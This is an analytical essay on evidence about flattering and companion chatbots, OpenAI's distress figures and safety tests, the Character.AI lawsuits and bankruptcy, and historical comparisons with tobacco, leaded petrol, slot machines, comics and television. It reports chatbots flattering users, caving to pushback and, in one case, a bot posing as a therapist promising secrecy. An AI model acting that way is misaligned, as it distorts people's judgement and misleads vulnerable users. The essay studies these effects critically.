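In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers set half the chatbots to endorse what the person had done and half to disapprove of it. People with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those with the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. In a separate experiment, the effect on people's judgement was about the same whether they believed the advice came from a person or from an AI.

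The comparison may make flattery look more powerful than it is, because the difference between a chatbot that says you were right and one that says you were wrong combines the effects of praise and criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one, and found in a study of 1,099 people that a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more. The two teams measured different things, but some of the 25% probably came from the criticism.

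Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those with chatbots discussed personal matters with them every other day. By the end, people with a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent just as much time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The researchers think this made friends and relatives seem worse by comparison.

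The effect is small and the team had labelled the measure exploratory, so another group should try to replicate it. But the experiment compared two chatbots that differed only in how they responded to people's views, so it is better evidence about a design choice than almost any of the experiments in which people quit social media.

Many people, but far from all, prefer flattering chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. Opinion online is also split. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) classified user discussions of ChatGPT and found serious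 concern about sycophancy in about 9% of them and positive feelings about it in about 10%.

A company may gain nothing by making its chatbot more flattering than it already is. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, on published benchmarks under different standing instructions.

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate after the user pushed back |
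|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then used these versions, or a mildly flattering one, to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the flattering versions no higher than the one without special instructions. Their opinions and the quality of their emails differed little between versions. With about 50 people per version in each task, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

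If the result holds up, companies have little commercial reason to repeat the April update, but they also have a reason not to make their models much more candid. The ordinary version was already wrong about 40% of the time when a user kept insisting on a different answer.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Flattery matters more if people come to rely on a chatbot for company. In early 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked papers on this kind of reliance. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as affection or a request for support. The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed any given sign, while a small number showed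 it in more than half of their conversations.

The second paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a four-week randomised trial. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished. Each person received one of three versions (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of task (personal topics, impersonal topics or free choice).

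At the end of a month-long randomised trial, people who had used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomised the version and the task, but participants decided how long to chat, so this does not prove that heavy use causes loneliness. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but the analysis cannot adjust for what happened to them during the month.

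The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The findings on voice are hard to interpret for a different reason. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. But the voices also led people to use ChatGPT for longer, with 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice compared with 4.4 for text. Voice and text users with the same amount of use may therefore differ in other ways, which loses some of the benefit of randomising them.

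Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) looked at longer relationships and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. Critics fear this pattern, but it may also arise because lonely people are more likely to keep a companion.

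There is also good evidence that companion chatbots help people, at least in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, college students who used a wellbeing companion app for six weeks felt better than students without it. But in one study, texting every day with a randomly chosen student reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion chatbot, although the students had met briefly in person first.

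The choice of baseline matters as much for companion chatbots as it does for feeds. Talking to a chatbot may be better than spending the evening alone but worse than spending it with a friend. Whether chatbots do harm overall depends largely on which of these they replace, and a short experiment cannot show that.

### What OpenAI's counts of distress mean

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies these shares to about 800 million weekly users, which gives 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others,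 with some people in more than one group.

OpenAI warns that its software produces false alarms, and even a small error rate matters a lot when cases are this rare. For example, if 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, the software might detect 80 of them and wrongly flag 70 other users, or 0.07% of the rest. The total of 150 would match the published 0.15%, but nearly half of those flagged would not be planning suicide, and the software would have missed 20 people who are.

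Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal, and some of them may turn to ChatGPT because it is free and available at any hour. To find out whether the product makes things worse, OpenAI would have to compare similar people using different versions. If a flattering update raised the share of users with suicidal conversations from 0.15% to 0.18%, a test would need about 290,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but a test on "a small number" of them, as in April 2025, could miss it.

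The result would still need careful interpretation, because people may mention suicidal thoughts more often to a chatbot they trust more without the chatbot causing them, and it might even help. To tell whether it had helped or harmed people, OpenAI would have to ask them how they were some weeks later, which raises questions of privacy and consent.

### How companies test for flattery and reliance

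OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, and software checks whether each reply follows the company's guidelines. In October 2025, OpenAI reported large improvements over the August version of GPT-5.

| Subject of the conversation | August version | October version |
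|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% acceptable | 92% acceptable |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% acceptable | 91% acceptable |
| Emotional reliance | 50% acceptable | 97% acceptable |

Clinicians found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, a substantial improvement but smaller than some of the automatic scores suggest. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that experts do not always know what a good answer would be.

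Outside researchers have developed their own tests of flattery. In one that Naveed and Fain used, researchers give the model the same quarrel twice, once from each side. If its answers clear both people of wrongdoing, at least one answer is flattering. This avoids having to decide who was right, the main problem with using a Reddit forum as the standard.

Reliance is harder to test because it is a pattern in someone's life rather than a property of one reply. A model can recommend seeing friends in every conversation and still be the reason someone stays at home. The October scores show that the replies came much closer to what OpenAI wants, but not that users became less dependent.

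The companies have mixed incentives. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to return. OpenAI considers patterns of use, among other results, before a launch, but it has not said how much they count. After the April update, it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

How a chatbot earns money should affect how hard its maker tries to increase use. The company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so a subscriber who asks two useful questions a day can be more profitable than one who talks all night, as long as both renew. Advertising would change this, because each extra conversation would be another chance to show an ad, as extra use is on Facebook. Subscription companion apps fall somewhere in between, since users renew mainly because they are attached to the character.

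### Character.AI and the lawsuits

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, partners, therapists and fictional characters. Fang and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 queries a second at its height, a fifth of Google Search's volume. Character.AI has since faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, along with investigations by American states and foreign regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

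OpenAI has faced similar claims. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm* mentions a family's lawsuit over ChatGPT's part in a boy's death. In September 2025 the company announced stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had also begun sending conversations showing acute distress to a slower model that applies safety guidelines more reliably.

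Section 230 is a much poorer fit as a defence in these cases than in the social media trials, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model and not from other users. The evidence is also more direct. A family suing over a chatbot may have a transcript of what it wrote on the night their child died, whereas a family suing Instagram has to reconstruct how the feed affected their child over several years.

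Causation is still difficult to prove. A child who confides in a chatbot about suicide may already have been in danger. A transcript can show whether the chatbot encouraged the child, offered a method or merely failed to help, but not what would have happened if the child had talked to nobody. For a claim about design, the most useful comparison is with a safer version of the same chatbot. OpenAI's own scores show that it could make one by October 2025, though they don't prove it could have done so a year earlier.

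Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The filing is not evidence that the claims against it were true, since a company can go bankrupt from the cost of lawsuits it would have won, or for unrelated reasons. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the company's app, brand and models, with an offer worth more than $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Colin Adams, the chief executive, said users' safety had remained a priority and that the new owner was committed to the same standards.

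The bids total a little over $52 million, which would cover fewer than nine jury awards the size of K.G.M.'s in Los Angeles, even if no other creditor took a share. Buyers in this kind of bankruptcy sale usually take the business free of earlier claims, so families may have to recover any damages from what is left of the old company.

The sale has also raised the question of what happens to users' conversations. In tests by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes this from a court filing by the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia, and argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold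 for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that the buyer was formed only in November and that a hearing on 7 and 8 December would decide whether the deals could go ahead.

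## Comparisons with tobacco, leaded petrol, slot machines and comic books

People who want tighter rules for social media and chatbots often compare them with cigarettes, leaded petrol or slot machines. People who think the danger is exaggerated compare the alarm with the campaign against comic books in the 1950s. Both sides infer that because the new product visibly resembles an old one, it probably has similar effects. This is a reasonable first guess only if the shared features are the ones that made the old product harmful or harmless.

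### How researchers linked smoking to lung cancer

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. People were smoking many more cigarettes, but they were also breathing more exhaust fumes and dust from tarred roads, so the rise alone could not show the cause. The argument over smartphones and teenage depression began with the same kind of evidence.

Richard Doll, a doctor, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, went further in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). They compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other diseases. Nearly all the men smoked, which made the comparison difficult. Only two of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, against 27 of the 649 other men. The ratio of the odds of being a smoker in the two groups is:

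(647 / 2) / (622 / 27) ≈ 14

That figure is very rough because only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers. But among the men who smoked, those with lung cancer also tended to smoke more: 26% of them smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others.

The interviewers usually knew who had lung cancer, so they might have unintentionally recorded heavier smoking for those patients. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had also questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have the disease. These people's recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer. Although the cancer patients were slightly less likely to say that they inhaled, Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "a factor, and an important factor", as Doll recalled in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (2000).

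In 1964 the *Summaries and Conclusions* of a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General combined seven studies that had followed 1,123,000 men. Smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. They died of coronary heart disease at only 1.7 times the rate, but because heart disease is so common, it accounted for 45% of the extra deaths among smokers, while lung cancer accounted for 16%. The committee considered the link with lung cancer proven, but not the link with heart disease. It still judged it more prudent to assume that smoking caused heart disease than to wait for certainty.

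Smoking's effect on heart disease is a better precedent for social media than its effect on lung cancer. Like heart disease, depression is common and has many causes, so a small increase in risk could affect many people and still be difficult to prove. But the increase is much smaller than with smoking. A 0.05 SD rise in average distress, as in the earlier example, multiplies the share of teenagers above a clinical threshold by only about 1.09. Bias in an ordinary survey could easily produce a ratio that close to 1, though the same bias would hardly affect a ratio of 10.

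Social media also has more obvious benefits than smoking. The 1964 committee believed that smoking had benefits, mainly for mental health, but it knew no way to measure them and did not try to weigh them against the harm. Leaving them out mattered little because the harm was so large. But people use social media to keep in touch with friends, and its average harm is small, so counting the benefits could easily change the conclusion.

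### What the tobacco companies hid and what they paid

In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major American cigarette makers had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for 50 years. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her finding that they had also suppressed research. The ruling covered how they manipulated cigarette design to optimise nicotine delivery, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* reports that the corrective statements she ordered did not run until 2017 and 2018 because the companies kept appealing.

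Critics compare Meta to the tobacco companies because it stopped and did not publish Project Mercury, a study of people leaving Facebook. The comparison is fair on openness, but the tobacco companies were denying a very large effect that dozens of independent studies had found, whereas the published experiments on leaving Facebook found small effects. A company may hide a result because it is alarming or because it would bring bad press, so hiding it is better evidence of the company's conduct than of the size of the harm.

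The tobacco case also shows that disease and addiction are separate questions, since researchers could establish that cigarettes cause cancer without agreeing on what addiction meant. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* notes that the committee called smoking a "habituation" rather than an addiction, partly because experts disagreed about the definition of addiction. Researchers have the same disagreement about social media.

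In 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. They raised prices to cover the cost, which discouraged some people from smoking. A free platform cannot pass a penalty on to its users in this way, so a payment of the same size would not by itself reduce use. The tobacco deal also gave the states a reason to impose costs on rival firms that had not signed, much as Meta's 2026 settlement does.

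Many other measures, including taxes and smoke-free laws, also affected smoking rates over the following decades, so one settlement alone cannot explain the decline. Public opinion had begun to change much earlier. The share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. A 1965 law also required a warning on every packet.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

Doctors still use a list from Hill's *The Environment and Disease* (1965) to judge whether an association is causal. People usually call its nine items the Bradford Hill criteria, but Hill called them viewpoints and said none was essential. The table applies them to smoking and to the claim that social media causes distress in teenagers.

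| Viewpoint | Smoking and lung cancer | Social media and teenage distress |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: how large is the association? | About ten times the risk | Small on average |
| Consistency: do different studies agree? | Nearly all of 36 studies did | Results vary by age, sex and method |
| Specificity: is the effect limited to certain outcomes? | Lung cancer rose far more than other causes of death | Critics blame it for many different problems |
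| Temporality: did the cause come first? | People smoked for years before falling ill | Sometimes, but unhappy teenagers may also go online more |
| Gradient: does more exposure bring more harm? | Deaths rose steadily with daily cigarettes | Unclear, partly because hours are a poor measure |
| Plausibility: is there a credible mechanism? | Smoke contains chemicals that cause cancer in animals | Lost sleep and social comparison are credible |
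| Coherence: does it fit the wider facts? | Lung cancer rose along with cigarette use | The rise after 2011 fits better than the fall after 2021 |
| Experiment: does removing the cause help? | Risk fell among people who stopped | Randomised breaks bring small benefits |
| Analogy: do similar causes have similar effects? | Hardly needed | Depends on the analogy |

There is better experimental evidence on social media than there was on smoking in 1964, because nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for 30 years. The social media experiments provide fairly good evidence of a small effect. Austin Bradford Hill warned against dismissing a cause merely because the association is slight. Meningococcal bacteria cause meningitis, for example, even though most people who carry them never fall ill.

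The dose-response gradient is harder to assess. Hill noted that researchers often lack a good measure of exposure. Hours on Instagram are a bad measure because a girl who spends two hours messaging her friends has the same recorded dose as one who spends two hours watching dieting videos.

Hill also gave an example relevant to arguments about design. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners at a nickel refinery in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one death expected from the national rate. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, which is normally very rare. No man who joined after the refinery changed its processes in 1923 had developed nasal cancer. Hill found the evidence of a serious hazard convincing even though nobody knew which substance was responsible.

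A product can be shown to be harmful without knowing which part of it causes the harm. Plaintiffs suing over autoplay have a harder task because they blame a specific part. A regulator who doesn't know which part is harmful has to restrict the whole product or guess. The refinery's owners may have been lucky in what they changed.

Hill thought the strength of evidence needed for a restriction should depend on what people would have to give up. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence and replace a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people stop smoking. By that standard, the present evidence may justify silencing notifications at night, since teenagers would lose very little. Banning accounts for everyone under 16 would take away much more, so it needs stronger evidence.

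### Leaded petrol and the missing blood test

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from "knocking", a fault that wasted power and could damage the engine. The additive's makers did not intend to poison anyone, but lead was a known poison, and the warnings came early. Five workers died in 1924 after exposure to the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The next year Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease at Harvard, was among those who warned that exhaust fumes would endanger the public.

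Sales continued, and for about 40 years the industry paid for most of the research on whether leaded petrol was safe. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in people who had no known exposure to it, and argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. The people Kehoe had treated as unexposed had also absorbed lead, though somewhat less than the people he compared them with.

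If Haidt is right that social media also harms pupils who don't use it, they can't serve as an unaffected comparison group. Patterson had a similar problem with lead, but he could get around it by studying old ice and other natural records from before the pollution. There is no equivalent record of how teenagers in 2026 would feel in a world without Instagram, and surveys from 2005 describe a world that differed in many other ways.

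Blood tests helped to settle the argument over leaded petrol. They measured each child's exposure without relying on parents' memories, and researchers could compare the results with children's scores on intelligence tests. The tests also showed the effect of policy changes. Average blood lead in the United States fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, as the use of lead in petrol declined.

The harm from leaded petrol was too small for most children's parents to notice. But if lead lowered every child's IQ by three points, or 0.2 SD, the share of children with an IQ below 70 would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, an increase of more than half. Experiments suggest an effect of 0.05 SD for social media, a quarter of the 0.2 SD assumed here for lead.

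An equivalent of the blood test for lead would have to measure each person's exposure, change when the product changes, and predict later harm. The platforms' logs measure exposure better than a blood test does, since they list every video a person saw and for how long, but they cannot show how the videos affected that person. To study those effects, researchers would need to link the logs, with consent, to something measured outside the app, such as sleep, school attendance or medical records.

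Sleep is probably the best harm to measure first, because a wearable device can record it. A platform could switch off notifications at night for a random half of its teenage users and see within weeks whether they slept longer. The experiment would not cover loneliness, body image or political hostility, which have no physical measure.

Leaded petrol differs from engagement-optimised apps in how much choice people have and in how the harm can be remedied. Nobody could opt out of breathing exhaust, whereas people choose to open an app, though they may feel pressure from friends or act out of habit. Refiners could take the lead out of petrol and leave drivers with almost the same product. A feed may have no single harmful ingredient to remove, since replacing the engagement ranking changed attitudes only slightly, at least in experiments on individuals.

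### Slot machines and time on device

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent 15 years studying video slot machines and the people who play them. Her book *Addiction by Design* (2012) describes an industry that designs everything from the chair to the software for maximum "time on device", in the words of her publisher, Princeton University Press. TikTok and YouTube have tried to increase viewing time, which is a very similar measure. Of the four comparisons, slot machines are the closest in mechanism.

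Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026) lists the features that Schüll believes slot machines share with apps. People play alone, so nobody else gives them a cue to stop. The game is fast, has no natural end, and keeps offering players something close to what they want. Together these features can produce what gamblers call the "machine zone", a trance in which they lose track of time. Some told Schüll they wore adult nappies so they would not have to leave the machine.

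Speed matters to a casino for a simple reason:

average loss per hour = games per hour × bet × share the machine keeps

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's review of Schüll's book, reports that buttons and video reels made games three to four times faster, and that the gaming company Bally aims for 3.5 seconds a game. At that speed, a player plays about 1,030 games an hour. If each bet is 50 cents and the machine keeps a hypothetical 10%, the player loses about $51 an hour on average. At a third of the speed, the loss would be about $17.

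Gamblers' behaviour supports Schüll's view that many of them don't play to win. Some dislike winning because it interrupts the rhythm, and some jam the button down so the machine plays by itself. People who scroll for an hour and can't remember what they saw may be in a similar state.

The claim that apps tease people is weaker. Jonathan Morrow, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that apps work out what people want, then hold it back and offer something close instead. But in published descriptions, ranking systems put the items with the highest predicted scores near the top. Predictions are often wrong and good videos are scarce, so a feed can still give unpredictable rewards, and these can keep people scrolling even if no one designed the feed to withhold anything.

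Slot machines, by contrast, mislead players by design. The software can make winning symbols much rarer than the reels suggest, and can place them just above or below the winning line so that a loss looks like a near miss. A machine may also flash and play music when someone bets 50 cents and gets 20 back. This is deceptive whatever the designers' motives, because the display makes the odds look better than they are or a loss look like a gain.

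A feed's rewards come from other people, and some, such as news from a friend, are worth having. The average slot machine player loses money over an hour, while an hour on Instagram may leave someone better or worse off. This makes the harm from gambling much easier to measure. A rule designed for casinos, where longer play is nearly always worse for the player, may therefore be too blunt for an app.

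Casinos and social media companies have offered similar remedies. The American Gaming Association, which represents casinos, funds research into the causes of addiction and has insisted that "the problem is not in the products they abuse, but within the individuals". Some casinos let gamblers set spending limits in advance, which a game designer in Schüll's book compared to seat belts that people can refuse to wear. People can also ignore TikTok's videos telling them to take a break, and the videos leave the feed unchanged.

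### Comic books, radio and the cycle of panics

In 1954 the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comic books for crime and other problems among young people. The US Senate held televised hearings that year, and publishers adopted a strict self-regulatory code. The code "all but destroyed" horror, crime and adventure comics, according to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), an article by the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, which defends comics against censorship.

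Wertham's files became widely available in 2010, and Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, compared them with his book. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.'d comic book industry* reports that Wertham had split the words of one 15-year-old boy among what appeared to be five boys. He also blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old girl he had never met, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had run away from home and had trouble reading. Tilley wrote for Boing Boing (2013) that some of the evidence was unaltered, but the changes were too many to put down to carelessness.

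Honest case notes would not have proved that comics caused delinquency either. More than 90% of American children read comics at the time, so about 90 of every 100 young offenders would have been readers even if comics had no effect. Doll and Hill had the same problem, since about 96% of the men without lung cancer smoked. They addressed it by using a comparison group and asking how much each person smoked. Wertham had no comparison group and did not ask how much each child read, which is a better reason to distrust his book's conclusion than the alarm among adults.

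Defenders of social media can fairly cite the comic book case against arguments that rely on a few tragic stories, but it does little to answer randomised experiments or a company's own documents. Tilley's work shows that Wertham's book is not good evidence that comics did harm, but it does not show that comics were harmless.

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, places comics in a longer series. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared them to alcoholics. Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages:

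1. The public becomes worried about a new technology, usually because of its effect on children.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for an answer.
3. Scientists start again from basic questions because they have little theory to carry over from the last technology.
4. Their results arrive too slowly to guide policy, and a newer technology attracts the public's attention.

Much of the early research on social media fits the third stage, since it didn't distinguish between kinds of "screen time" or between teenagers. Orben argues that researchers made the same mistake with radio and television before they began to ask which programmes affected which children.

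But the cycle explains why people worry without showing whether they are right. A list of past panics also leaves out the fears that came true, because nobody now calls the concern about cigarettes or leaded petrol a panic. Radio, comics and novels are on the list because the fears about them now look foolish, so someone who looks only at those cases will conclude that such fears are always wrong.

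Orben also recognises that by the time the harm from a technology is clear, people may depend on it so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive. She is still sceptical of restricting technologies as a precaution, because doing so tends to mean ignoring their benefits.

### What television did and did not do

The panic over television is the most informative of the old ones because economists later measured some of television's effects. Television reached American cities at different times, partly because the government stopped issuing new station licences between 1948 and 1952. Economists could therefore compare cities that got it early with cities that got it late, much as a later study did with Facebook's arrival at colleges.

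In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) used the 1965 test results of more than 300,000 pupils. They compared pupils of different ages in the same area, only some of whom had grown up with television from birth. They estimated that each extra year of television before school raised later scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. The estimate is uncertain, but it rules out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year.

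That is strong evidence against the worst fears about children's minds, though a loss of 0.03 SD a year would add up to 0.15 SD over five years. The study also covers only young children, long-term effects and the programmes of the 1950s. The benefits were largest for children whose parents had less education or did not mainly speak English at home. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain this by arguing that the effect of television depends on what a child would otherwise be doing, which is equally true of a feed or a companion chatbot.

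Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used the same staggered arrival of television and found that it lowered turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 2% a decade, enough to explain half of the decline in midterm turnout since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years was smaller and not statistically significant. People with television read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio, both of which covered local politics better. In 1952 they were also less able to name the candidates.

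This happened because television was more entertaining than newspapers, and it did not require harmful programmes. The public had worried about television's effect on children's minds, while some early observers had expected it to strengthen democracy. Both expectations turned out to be largely wrong, so public anxiety about one effect of social media is a poor guide to where the harm, if any, will be.

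### How an analogy can settle the question in advance

The table compares the cases. The entries for social media summarise evidence that is still changing.

| Case | What the makers wanted | How harm arose, or might arise | Size of effect | Delay | Who bore the harm | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Sales and continued smoking | Toxic smoke, with nicotine to keep people smoking | About ten times the risk of lung cancer | Decades | Mostly smokers | Higher prices, warnings and restrictions together |
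| Leaded petrol | Better engines | People absorbed lead from exhaust | Small for each child, large for a population | Years | Everyone, especially children | Removing the lead |
| Slot machines | Time on device | Fast, solitary play with no natural end | Ruinous for some players | Varies | Heavy players and their families | Unclear; voluntary limits leave the machine unchanged |
| Comic books | Sales | Children supposedly copied crimes | None reliably shown | None shown | Publishers and readers, through the code | No remedy shown to be necessary |
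| Television | Audiences for advertisers | Entertainment displaced local news | Half the fall in turnout between presidential elections | Years to decades | Voters and local politics | None identified |
| Social media | Engagement | Lost sleep, comparison, hostile posts | Usually small on average, perhaps large for a few | Unknown | Users and some non-users | Too early to say |

Each comparison suggests a different remedy. If social media is like tobacco, the natural response is to discourage everyone from using it. If it is like leaded petrol, engineers should find the harmful part and remove it. The slot machine comparison suggests limiting speed and session length, and the comic book comparison suggests leaving the product alone.

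The choice also affects how people interpret new evidence. Suppose one person starts from tobacco and thinks there is an 80% chance that social media does serious harm, while another starts from comic books and puts the chance at 10%. A study then produces a result that is three times as likely if the harm is serious as if it is not. By the usual rule for updating a probability:

new odds = old odds × 3

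The first person's odds rise from 4 to 12, a probability of 92%. The second person's rise from 1/9 to 1/3, a probability of 25%. Both have treated the study correctly, and they still disagree almost as much as before. To bring the second person to 92%, the evidence would have to be 108 times as likely if the harm is serious as if it is not. Few studies of social media come close to that.

An analogy is more useful when it leads to a testable prediction. If feeds work like slot machines, adding a short delay between videos should reduce the use that people regret by more than the use they value. If feeds work like leaded petrol, a company should be able to reduce harm by removing some feature without much changing how people use the app. A platform could test both predictions on randomly chosen users within a few months.
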